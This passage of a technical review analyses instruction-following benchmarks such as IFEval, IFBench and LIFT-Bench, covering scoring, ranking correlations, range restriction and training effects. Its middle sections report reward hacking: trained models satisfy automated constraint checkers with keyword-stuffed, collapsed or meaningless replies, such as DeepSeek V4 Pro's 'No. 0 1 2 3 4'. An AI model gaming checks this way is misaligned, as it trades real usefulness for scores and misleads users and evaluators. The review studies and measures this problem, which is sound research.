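where N is the number of groups, and s is 1 if the model meets every scored constraint in version j of prompt i, and 0 otherwise. (Here k counts versions of a prompt, not constraints.) The table shows five of the 46 models they tested. The last column raises the IFEval score to the tenth power.

| Model | IFEval | reliable@10 | Relative drop | reliable@10 if failures were independent |
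|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% | 66% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% | 0.4% |

Reliable@10 is stricter than IFEval because it requires ten successes where IFEval requires one. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, therefore misread the 61.8% drop when they cite it as a fall in IFEval scores on reformulated prompts. If GPT-5 passed each version 95.9% of the time, independently, it would solve about 66% of the groups, but it solved 78%.

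Every model in the table scores higher than it would if its failures were independent, so the failures must fall largely in the same groups of prompts. This is expected because the ten versions of a prompt have similar constraints, and a model that is bad at counting words will fail several of them. The relative drop is also bound to be larger for models with lower scores, so it is a poor measure of consistency.

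IFEval scores predict the order of models on reworded prompts quite well. Across the 26 open models, the rank correlation between IFEval and reliable@10, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.89. The nine most reliable of the 20 proprietary models are each within one place of their IFEval rank. Dong and colleagues conclude that reliability is a separate property from accuracy, but their main example is unusual: Gemma-3-27B is 17th of the open models on IFEval and 7th on reliable@10. IFEval is less good at separating models with similar scores. Llama-3.3-70B leads the next open models by 0.8 points on IFEval and by about 8 points on reliable@10.

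Distractors lowered scores more than rephrasings did for both Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5, a difference the total does not show. Llama-3.3-70B passed the original and all three rephrasings for 88.9% of prompts, 3 points below its IFEval score. It passed the original and all three distractor variants for 80.0%, although the added constraints were compatible with the existing ones and did not count towards the score. For GPT-5, the figures were 90.4% with rephrasings and 86.5% with distractors. Adding even one constraint evidently makes the existing ones harder to meet, which is the load effect on a very small scale.

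GPT-5's score on reconfigured prompts fell in between, at 88.7%, but some of these prompts are harder than the originals because, for example, "around 450 words" allows a much narrower range of lengths than "at least 400". A pilot experiment gives cleaner evidence of inconsistency. Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer 48 prompts that specify a word count, varying the target from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many replies fail, even though any reply that meets the first limit also meets the second.

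A few faulty variants could greatly lower reliable@10 scores. If 1% of the variants were impossible to pass, no model could pass about 9% of the groups. Dong and colleagues screened the variants with a second language model, which caught 99.9% of 3,000 prompts containing deliberate errors, but natural errors may be harder to spot. They cite GPT-5's score as a sign that most of the test is sound. At least 78% of the groups can be solved, because GPT-5 solved them, but it is unclear how many of the rest can be.

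### Fifty-eight new constraints

For IFBench, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new types of constraint that a program can check, described in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. One requires two declarative sentences for every question in the response, another requires every Nth word to be in French, and a third requires every standard punctuation mark at least once. They added one or two of these constraints to each of 300 requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

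When IFBench launched, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet all scored below 50% on it. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. The gap alone can't establish this, because they deliberately looked for challenging constraints for IFBench. One requires a steady ratio of statements to questions, which most people would need several drafts to achieve, so a model could fail it without having overfit to IFEval.

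Those scores are now out of date. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent benchmarking company, dropped IFBench from its overall index because the test no longer separated frontier models well enough. In late November, the company's *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%, a difference of about one prompt in 300. Grok 4.3 was already out in June, so five months of new releases had not raised the top score.

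IFBench still separates open models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report on one family of open models, lists scores for seven open models, from 57.7% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 82.9% for Nemotron 3 Ultra. GLM-5.3 Flash has the best score of the seven on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, so its low IFBench score doesn't mean it is weak overall.

### How checkers become training rewards

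The rapid rise has an obvious possible cause. A program that scores replies for a benchmark can also score them during training, and Pyatkin and colleagues published the means to do it along with their test. Their training set, IFTrain, has 29 further constraint types that appear in neither benchmark. The training works as follows:

1. The developer takes ordinary requests and attaches checkable constraints to them, from IFTrain, from IFEval's list or from both.
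2. The model writes several replies to each prompt (16 in these experiments), and programs reward each reply for the constraints it meets.
3. The training algorithm compares the replies to the same prompt and adjusts the model so that the better-rewarded ones become more likely.
4. The process repeats over tens of thousands of prompts, and the model gets steadily better at whatever the programs check.

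Nothing in this loop checks whether the reply answers the request. For example, if the programs check the savings-account email only for the words "simplify" and "opportunity", a good email that leaves out "opportunity" gets half the reward of a meaningless list with both words.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, express the omission with Bayes' rule. For a request x, constraints c and a reply y,

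$$\log p(y \mid x, c) = \log p(c \mid x, y) + \log p(y \mid x) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is high when the reply meets the constraints, and the second is high when the reply is a plausible answer to the request without the constraints. A checker reward approximates only the first term, so training can raise the reward while the reply becomes less and less plausible as an answer, which researchers call reward hacking.

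IFEval doesn't detect the loss because it ignores content in the same way. It also uses many of the constraint types that developers train on. Zhou and Shbita point out that an instruction-following dataset made for Tülu 3 has the same structure as IFEval. Training on IFEval's constraint types can raise a model's score by many points, but some of that training won't help the model follow a different constraint.

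### What this training improves and harms

Pyatkin and colleagues tested the method on Tülu 3 8B, starting from a version already trained on pairs of better and worse replies. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare the general quality of replies, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. In the last row, training also rewarded the quality of replies, as rated by a separate model.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
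|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| After training with checkers | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |
| Checkers and quality reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | Not given | Not given |

The training carried over to constraints the model had not been trained on. IFBench scores rose by 19 points and IFEval scores by 11, although IFEval had less room to rise. The training removed 59% of failures on IFEval and 26% on IFBench.

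The training made the answers worse. One prompt was a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, to be answered in at least 972 words with certain keywords and at least six highlighted sections. An over-trained model just repeated the keywords in bold. Adding the quality reward reversed most of the drop on AlpacaEval 2, but it also removed more than three-quarters of the gain on IFBench.

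Further experiments show how closely the learned skill follows the training data. In one, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on IFTrain's 29 constraint types and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval scores but made little difference on IFBench. In another, they kept the constraint types the same and changed only the numbers. A model trained on a different range from the test's, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, did consistently worse on IFEval than a model trained on the same range.

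The last of the three compares two models built from Llama 3.1 8B. Tülu 3, which had been through earlier stages of training, scored 92.2 on IFEval and 44.6 on IFBench. The other model, which had no earlier training in following instructions and learned to reason before answering, scored 88.2 and 54.1. It was therefore almost 10 points better on unfamiliar constraints, despite its lower IFEval score. Both gaps are a little larger than sampling error would explain.

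Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better scores than training on prompts with fewer, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Developers can therefore partly teach a model to handle compound instructions by training it on prompts with more constraints.

More recent work casts doubt on whether higher IFBench scores mean better compliance in general. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Tülu 3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on checkable constraints, in five configurations. The average IFBench score rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while an LLM judge's rating of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. On three other benchmarks, whose graders also consider content and style, the trained models beat the originals in only 14 of 45 comparisons (five configurations on nine measures).

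The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning on showed a pattern typical of narrow learning. On ComplexBench, which has human-written instructions with about four constraints each, its score rose from 51.5% to 55.1% on format constraints, the category closest to the training constraints. Its scores on word choice and meaning each fell by about 3 points.

In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) report similar results for IFTrain, which barely helped with their document-drafting tasks and often led to reward hacking. As an alternative, they offer LIFT-Train, a training set that also rewards content.

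Yoon and colleagues also show that checker rewards need not have this effect. Their method, CALIF, adds a bonus when the original model, given only the request, assigns the reply about the same likelihood as its own replies. It gives no reward to suspiciously predictable replies, because a plain likelihood bonus led the model to repeat itself. With CALIF, the IFBench score rose less, to 34.6%, but answer quality did not fall, and the trained models won 40 of the 45 comparisons.

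Frontier models have this problem too. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was told to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the checker gave it full marks. Three LLM judges gave that reply an average of 2 out of 10, compared with 9.3 for the model's answer to the same request without the constraint. Among the frontier models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher IFBench scores tended to write worse answers. Some loss of quality is unavoidable when a constraint is awkward, but all the models faced the same constraints. A high rank on IFBench may therefore partly reflect a tendency to give worse answers in order to satisfy constraints.

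Training on either constraints or mathematics can also affect performance on the other. Wei and colleagues trained two base models with IFTrain's checkers and found that they solved fewer competition problems, even with 32 attempts at each. The models had begun to open with an answer instead of a derivation. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base's average success rate on IFEval rose by 6.5 points, but the share of prompts it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. It became more reliable on prompts it could already handle and lost its occasional successes on others. These are single training runs, but they show that a model's IFEval average can rise while the range of prompts it can solve shrinks.

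### Instructions that go against habit

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions that conflict with what models usually learn from human-written example answers. Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, fall into eight types. Some require code without comments, advice without lists or paragraph breaks, or a set number of spelling mistakes. Others require deliberately wrong answers, or change the instructions partway through a text. LLM judges mark the replies.

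o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini ranked near the top on both this test and IFEval, while most other models changed places considerably. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B fell from 5th on IFEval to 15th. Its English scores show where it struggled. It left out code comments 85% of the time when told to, but managed the required mix of right and wrong answers only 22% of the time. The reasoning version scored 58% on that type and did better overall, with 54% against 40%. Writing out its reasoning probably gives a model a chance to notice that its first impulse breaks the instruction.

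However, at least one of the eight types doesn't measure compliance. It gives the model a multiple-choice question with no correct option, and the model must point this out without being told to. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 6% on this type and the other version 35%, so it affects the overall ranking differently from the other types. Zhang and colleagues compare their instructions to IQ test puzzles and don't claim that they are useful in practice.

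Some of these constraints are quite ordinary, though. A company may well want advice without bullet points or code without comments. As noted earlier, models break coding rules more often when the rules go against their usual style, which suggests that this weakness matters at work. A model's IFEval rank is a poor guide to how well it will follow such a house style.

### A score for writing "AAA"

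A low IFEval score can be earned without any ability to follow instructions. Zhou and Shbita tested a program that answers every prompt with "AAA", and it scored 17.55. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, scored 19.72. "AAA" is short enough for any upper limit on length and contains no commas, so it passes the question about the first artificial ice rink.

A program that gives the same reply to every prompt can score well above zero on IFEval. This hardly matters for a model at 95%, since no fixed reply could come close to that, but it matters more for small models. Two weak models at 25% and 35% may be further apart than they look, because such a program could get about 70% of the first model's score.

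### Contamination, narrow training and sensitivity to wording

A high IFEval score could be misleading for three reasons. The model may have seen the test prompts during training, a problem that new prompts fix. It may have been trained on the 25 constraint types without learning to follow others, which new constraint types would expose. It may also respond differently to small changes in any prompt, and testing each request in several wordings accounts for this.

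Contamination has the weakest support. IFEval's prompts have been public since 2023, so models could easily have trained on them. But a model that had memorised the prompts should do noticeably worse when they are reworded, and rewording had the mildest effect of the changes in IFEval++. Contamination is still possible, because practice on a prompt probably helps with paraphrases of it too. Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of IFEval's prompts, removing only exact duplicates of the test prompts, and its reliable@10 rose steadily. IFBench can't settle this either, because it changes the prompts, constraint types and difficulty all at once.

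The evidence for narrow training is much better because it comes from controlled training runs. Pyatkin and colleagues varied the constraint types and number ranges used in training and found that IFEval scores changed with them. Yoon and colleagues found that as compliance with checkable constraints rose, compliance with other kinds mostly fell. Both studies used small models, and commercial developers rarely disclose what they train on, so how much narrow training explains the scores of GPT-5 or Grok 4.3 is unknown. The results in *Inverse IFEval* fit a broader version of this explanation, in which models learn the habits from ordinary example answers rather than from IFEval's constraints.

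IFEval++ mainly measures sensitivity to wording, which would exist even if no developer knew about IFEval. The word-limit pilot is the clearest example, because neither memorised prompts nor practice on a constraint type would easily explain failures at 610 words but not at 600.

Researchers could test directly for contamination, with little effort, by writing 541 new prompts with IFEval's 25 constraint types, in the same proportions and with similar numerical values, and keeping them private. A model that scores 96% on the old prompts and 90% on the new ones has probably benefited from seeing the old ones. If a model scores 96% on both but does badly on new constraints of equal difficulty, its training was too narrow.

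## Whether different tests put models in the same order

Narrow training may inflate IFEval scores, but if it inflates them all by similar amounts, the scores could still rank the models correctly. A correct ranking is enough for a buyer who only wants the better of two models.

### Agreement across benchmarks

When models differ widely in ability, most benchmarks put them in a similar order. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compares scores on popular benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, so models that do better on MMLU's questions about subjects such as law and medicine also tend to write better code. The average correlation is 0.82.

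The paper then uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. For 19 models and five benchmarks, this sum captures 90% of the variance. A second sum captures another 7% and mainly separates models that are relatively good at HumanEval and school mathematics from those that are relatively good at competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

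Larger samples give lower figures, but a single factor still explains most of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac put the share at 66% for 591 models, compared with 40 to 50% for general intelligence in people. They caution that their benchmarks were fairly similar, which may have raised the figure.

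Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, turned this agreement into a way of forecasting. An ordinary scaling law relates a model's performance to the computing power used to train it, and fitting one means training a series of models of different sizes. An observational scaling law uses models that are already public. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes the steps:

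1. Collect benchmark scores for many models (seven scores for each of 77 models) and reduce them to three principal components. A model's three values form its capability vector, s.
2. Assume that within a family of models, such as Llama 3.1, capabilities rise with the logarithm of training compute, c. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities.
3. For a new task, fit an S-shaped curve that turns capabilities into a score, b.

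In symbols, for a model in family f,

$$s \approx t_f \log c + v_f, \qquad b \approx \sigma(\beta^\top s + \alpha)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first component alone explained about 80% of the variance. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to forecast stronger ones, including on tasks where ability had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. They report that simple benchmarks precisely predicted how well models such as GPT-4 would work as agents.

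This is good evidence that benchmark scores help predict how models perform on longer and more complicated work. But the evidence is a trend across models ranging from weak to strong, and a curve can fit that trend well while still putting two similarly strong models in the wrong order.

### Model size and the common factor

Kearns argues that the common factor largely reflects model size. Larger models do better at almost everything, so when a sample mixes very different sizes, scores on any two tasks will correlate even if the tasks have nothing else in common. He used public leaderboard scores for 4,395 open models, with fewer than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters, on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. In a standard factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. Size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

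His alternative, the structured capabilities model, includes size explicitly. Capability k of model j, which has n parameters, is

$$C_{kj} = w_k \log n_j + e_{kj}$$

where w is the effect of size on that capability and e is whatever size doesn't explain. The score on task i is then

$$B'_{ij} = \sum_k L_{ik}\, C_{kj} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

L is how much the task draws on each capability, and ε is error specific to the task, such as the effect of its wording. B′ is the score, transformed to correct for lucky guesses and straighten the S-shaped curve. Principal component analysis has no term like ε, so its estimates of ability can include a benchmark's quirks.

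In this model, three capabilities replace the dominant factor and explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. These results support a weaker claim than Kearns's conclusion that the single factor was an illusion produced by size. He got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) when he transformed the scores without controlling for size, so the transformation seems to have broken up the factor. Controlling for size also lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

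His forecasts support the same conclusion. He held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out task to learn how those scores depended on the estimated capabilities, and predicted the top 20%.

| Predictor | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.47 |
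| Model size alone | 3.56 |

Model size alone was the worst predictor on all 19 tasks. If the common factor were only size, size would have predicted about as well as the other predictors did. Parameter count doesn't capture the quality of the training data and methods, which could also raise a model's scores on all the tests.

Kearns's model beat principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference is far from significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from one task. The tasks are also very different from compound instructions. All are multiple-choice, and the leaderboard took the most probable letter as the answer, as in the original MMLU procedure, so no model could lose marks for ignoring a required format. Adding the leaderboard's IFEval scores to this analysis would show how much of their variation the common factor explains.

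### Range restriction

A correlation between two tests usually shrinks when the models being compared are similar, even if the tests are as accurate as before. Suppose that eight models get these scores:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| Second test | 22 | 37 | 62 | 78 | 93 | 90 | 95 | 91 |

No model's two scores differ by more than 5 points. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.88 over all eight models but exactly zero over the best four. A difference of a few points is too small to reorder A and B but can easily reorder E and H. Statisticians call this effect range restriction.

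*IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) consists of 7,344 translation requests with added constraints, such as using the terms in a glossary, keeping a JSON structure intact or matching a level of formality. Of these requests, 2,838 combine two or three constraints. Programs check most kinds of constraint, and failing any of these checks gives the whole item a score of zero. An LLM judge grades style and use of context on a scale.

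Across 15 models, from Qwen3.5 0.8B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rank correlation between IFEval and the translation benchmark was 0.92. Among the eight best translators, it was 0.65. For IFBench, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.55. For the compound items alone, the correlations with IFEval calculated from the published scores were almost the same, at 0.92 and 0.66. Gemma 4 31B came second on IFEval and fifth on the translation benchmark, while Hy-MT2 7B, a model trained for translation, came sixth on IFEval and third on the translation benchmark.

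Sun and colleagues conclude that general instruction-following tests stop being reliable predictors where ranking matters. As advice to a buyer this is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that IFEval and their benchmark measure different things in strong models. Range restriction predicts most of the drop. If r is the correlation over all models, and u is the standard deviation of the selected models' scores divided by that of all the scores, the expected correlation among the selected models is

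$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

This formula is for correlations between scores, not ranks. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.96 across all 15 models. The standard deviation of the translation scores is 16.4 points across all 15 and 5.0 for the top eight, so u is 0.30. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.74 for the top eight, and the actual correlation is 0.69.

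Eight models are also too few to estimate the true correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval around a rank correlation of 0.65 runs from roughly -0.1 to 0.93, so the data fit anything from no relationship to one as close as in the full set. The p-value that Sun and colleagues print beside the 0.65, 0.105, belongs to a second measure of rank agreement, Kendall's tau, which was 0.47. The p-value for the 0.65 is about 0.08. Neither value is evidence that the relationship is absent. Narrowing the interval to between 0.5 and 0.76 would take nearly 80 models of comparable strength. The eight models also come from only three developers (Google, Tencent and Alibaba), and two were trained specifically for translation, an advantage that we wouldn't expect IFEval to predict.

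The high correlation over all 15 models (0.92) needs as much caution as the low one over eight. Sun and colleagues also scored the quality of each translation with xCOMET, which ignores the added constraints. By their published figures, IFEval's rank correlation with translation quality is 0.90, almost the same as its correlation with compliance. Psychologists expect a valid test to correlate more with tests of the same ability than with tests of other abilities. IFEval shows hardly any of this property, called discriminant validity, on these figures. Most of the 0.92 probably comes from large, well-trained models being better in general.

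The order can change even within one benchmark. Hy-MT2 7B leads Qwen3.5 27B 89.7 to 82.5 on translations with a single constraint, but trails it 72.7 to 78.8 on those with several. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because the compound items use easier constraints in a different mix. Still, someone who used the single-constraint scores to choose between these models for compound requests would have picked the one that scored lower on them.

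Strong models' IFEval scores lie close together, so range restriction may also explain some of the rank changes that Dong and colleagues and *Inverse IFEval* report.

### Constraints on a section and on a whole response

If two models change places by a wide margin from one test to another, the tests must measure partly different things, because range restriction alone can't cause such a large reversal. Goldstein and colleagues found such a reversal with LIFT-Bench, a set of 784 document-drafting tasks.

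Most of these tasks give the model a topic and an outline and attach constraints to particular sections. For example, the section on the history of the ice hockey world championships must be in German, explain how the tournament began and use the word "tournament" at least three times. The other tasks have no outline, and their constraints apply to the whole response. Programs check language, capital letters, emoji and word counts, and an LLM judge checks content, tables, lists and code. The score is a weighted average over individual constraints, so it is closer to a constraint-level pass rate than to a joint one.

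Goldstein and colleagues ran 17 models eight times on each task. The table shows nine of them.

| Model | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
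| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano both score 0.71 when the constraints apply to the whole response. When the constraints apply to sections, GPT-5.5 scores 0.96 and GPT-5 nano scores 0.59. A single ranking of models by their ability to follow many instructions therefore can't account for both results.

The number of constraints explains part of the reversal. A document with an outline can have up to 80 constraints, while a whole-response task has at most ten. To measure the effect of this difference, Goldstein and colleagues held the number of constraints on a section fixed and added constraints elsewhere in the document, in three steps. With each step, the section's score fell by 0.4% for Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for GPT-5 nano. Adding constraints to other parts of the text therefore has little effect on frontier models but a large effect on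 GPT-5 nano, particularly when the added constraints are about content.

Among tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one model did significantly worse on whole-response tasks. GPT-5 nano's higher average on whole-response tasks therefore seems to reflect their having fewer constraints, not the model being better at them. LIFT-Bench appears to measure at least two skills: keeping track of many constraints spread over a document, and satisfying several constraints in the same text. The second is closer to the savings-account email, where every constraint applies to the same few sentences. Constraints on separate sections are more like a series of small tasks.

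Two weaknesses in the benchmark affect the size of these gaps. Goldstein and colleagues did not check each task's constraints for contradictions, which are more likely when up to ten constraints apply to one text. Impossible combinations would lower every model's whole-response score and could hide real differences between models. The judge is also lenient. It passed 45 of the 78 answers that human annotators had failed, and 68 of them when it received the full request and the whole document, so strict judging is unlikely to explain the low whole-response scores.

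GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 nano show the most extreme contrast in the data. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of task, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.61, or 0.75 without GPT-5 nano. Among the ten models that do best with sections, the correlation is only about 0.3, though range restriction applies here too.

Training experiments give more direct evidence of how much the two abilities overlap. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on each kind of task separately and on both together.

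| Training of Qwen3-32B | Constraints on sections | Constraints on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.691 | 0.604 |
| Section tasks only | Not given | 0.805 |
| Whole-response tasks only | 0.798 | Not given |
| Both | 0.919 | 0.896 |

Training on section tasks alone produced about two-thirds of the gain on whole-response tasks that training on the mixture did. Training on whole-response tasks alone produced about half of the mixture's gain on section tasks. The two skills evidently have much in common, but a model trained on only one still has much to learn about the other.

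### Similar averages, different failures

The type of constraint also affects which model scores highest. Purpura and colleagues' benchmark, MOSAIC, has 4,000 prompts, each with one to 20 of their 21 business-writing constraints. They tested seven models, all now old, and published a pass rate for every constraint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B tied with an average of 93% across the 21 constraints.

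With the product rule, the published rates give a rough forecast of how the two models would handle the savings-account email.

| Constraint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three paragraphs | 85% | 81% |
| No sentence over 25 words | 100% | 100% |
| {{FirstName}} as form of address | 99% | 84% |
| Required words | 94% | 89% |
| Forbidden words | 100% | 81% |
| One given tone | 99% | 100% |
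| A reason for every claim | 93% | 80% |
| Correct figures | 99% | 100% |
| **Forecast for all eight** | **73%** | **39%** |

The forecast for Claude is nearly twice the forecast for Llama, although the average alone would give 55% for both, because Llama's failures are concentrated on constraints that this email contains. Another email could reverse the order. Llama organised text into dashed lists 99% of the time when told to, against 66% for Claude, and met a target range for reading ease 81% of the time, against 60%. For a request with just those two constraints, the forecasts are 79% for Llama and 40% for Claude.

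The true joint rates would be lower, because the scoring is generous. Each reply gets a score between 0 and 1 on each constraint, and 0.5 counts as a pass. A reply can therefore pass the 25-word sentence limit even if half of its sentences are too long. Easy constraints also bring the two models' averages closer. Both models pass at least 98% of the time on 11 of the 21 constraints, including clear purpose and positive language.

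Other models have even sharper weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1 8B averaged 86% over all constraints but followed the instruction to use dashed lists only 7% of the time. The checker counts lines that begin with a dash, so a model that marks its lists with asterisks would fail every time. Using asterisks would be a trivial habit, but a company whose software expects dashes would still have to reject the reply.

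The order in which a prompt lists its constraints may favour some models over others. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models complied more with constraints near the start of the list, while Claude, Gemini and Mixtral complied more with those near the end. Which model did best also depended on the number of constraints. Qwen3 8B had the highest average compliance when prompts had up to about six constraints, but it was among the models whose compliance fell most beyond 15.

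### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation describes the models in the sample, and it may not hold once developers train for one of the tests. Goldstein and colleagues showed how by starting two training runs from the same model, Qwen2.5-7B. One used IFTrain, which rewards only constraints that a program can check, and the other used LIFT-Train, which also rewards required content. Neither run trained on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench, two instruction-following tests written by people.

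| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench, English | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

The two trained models have the same size and origin. The IFTrain version ranks first on IFEval and IFBench and second on the other three tests. Its IFEval score rose by 5 points, while its scores on both outside tests fell slightly. The differences on the outside tests are small enough to be due to chance, and the LIFT-Train version's large gain on LIFT-Bench was expected because LIFT-Train uses the same kind of task and scoring. But the higher IFEval score did not bring better compliance elsewhere, which a correlation across existing models could not have shown.

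During IFTrain training, the median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and to 18 after 390, as the model learned to write the required words and little else. With LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words. The two differ in prompt format and topic as well as in what they reward, so Goldstein and colleagues also trained on LIFT-Train's whole-response tasks alone, which have a similar format to IFTrain's. Reply length still did not collapse. The content reward is therefore the likely reason LIFT-Train's replies stayed long, although the topics still differed.

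A rank correlation also doesn't measure the level of performance. Qwen3.5 0.8B, Qwen3.5 2B and Gemini 3.1 Pro rank in the same order on IFEval as on Sun and colleagues' compound translations, but they score 55, 67 and 96 on IFEval and 7, 25 and 85 on the translations. Used as a forecast, the IFEval score would be 11 points too high for Gemini and more than 40 points too high for either Qwen model.

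Many models on public leaderboards are slight variations on one another, so 4,395 models provide fewer than 4,395 independent observations. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 partly to remove near-duplicates, whereas Kearns kept every model with complete results.

### How often benchmark makers check

Most benchmarks are published without the evidence needed to judge whether their rankings would hold on other tests. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

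| What the paper did | Share of 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The first row sets a low bar, because a paper only had to argue that its tasks resemble real work. The third row covers the check closest to a test of predictive validity, which fewer than a third of the papers included. Five in six papers included nothing to help readers tell a real lead from sampling error.

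These percentages are approximate, because the reviewers often disagreed. When two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also point out that many benchmarks unintentionally measure compliance. About a fifth of them require a specific output format, such as JSON, which some models have difficulty producing. A model that handles formats badly will also score lower on tests of knowledge and reasoning that require them, which may be another reason why benchmarks correlate.

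The review stops at 2024, and some newer work on instruction following does better. Goldstein and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for every average, and Sun and colleagues tested all 15 of their models on both IFEval and IFBench to see whether the rankings matched.

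## Tests built from realistic prompts and conversations

In most of the experiments described so far, the prompt gives one short task and all its constraints at once. At work, people also add requirements during a conversation, write pages of standing rules, or leave a requirement unstated because any colleague would know it. Several newer tests are designed to reproduce these conditions.

### Constraints woven into a conversation

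ComplexIF has a verifiable split of 1,245 tasks whose constraints a program can check, and a rubric split of 1,471 tasks that LLM judges mark against lists of yes-or-no criteria. Xu and colleagues built the verifiable tasks in four steps:

1. A language model strips every output requirement from a request in an existing benchmark, leaving a bare topic.
2. A program draws one to three constraints from IFBench's list.
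3. A simulated user plans four to ten messages about the topic. The first constraint goes into the opening message and any others into later ones, reworded to sound natural. If the rewording loses a number or a quoted phrase, the task is dropped.
4. GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant and then writes up to eight final replies. The task survives if at least one of them meets every constraint.

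The model under test receives the finished conversation, including the other model's replies, and writes only the last reply. In one task, the user first asks for a poem in which an unquoted explanation follows every quoted phrase. Two messages later, the user adds that the last word of each sentence must begin the next one. In the final message, the user asks only for a more elegant revision, so the model has to keep both rules without a reminder. Claude Opus 4.6 failed because it ended a sentence with "sea" and began the next with "Sea-light".

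Xu and colleagues built the rubric split from 517 prompts that human experts wrote for *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). They kept the structure of the prompts and changed the topics. The criteria include keeping to a persona, and a typical task has six. The table gives joint pass rates for eight of the 14 models.

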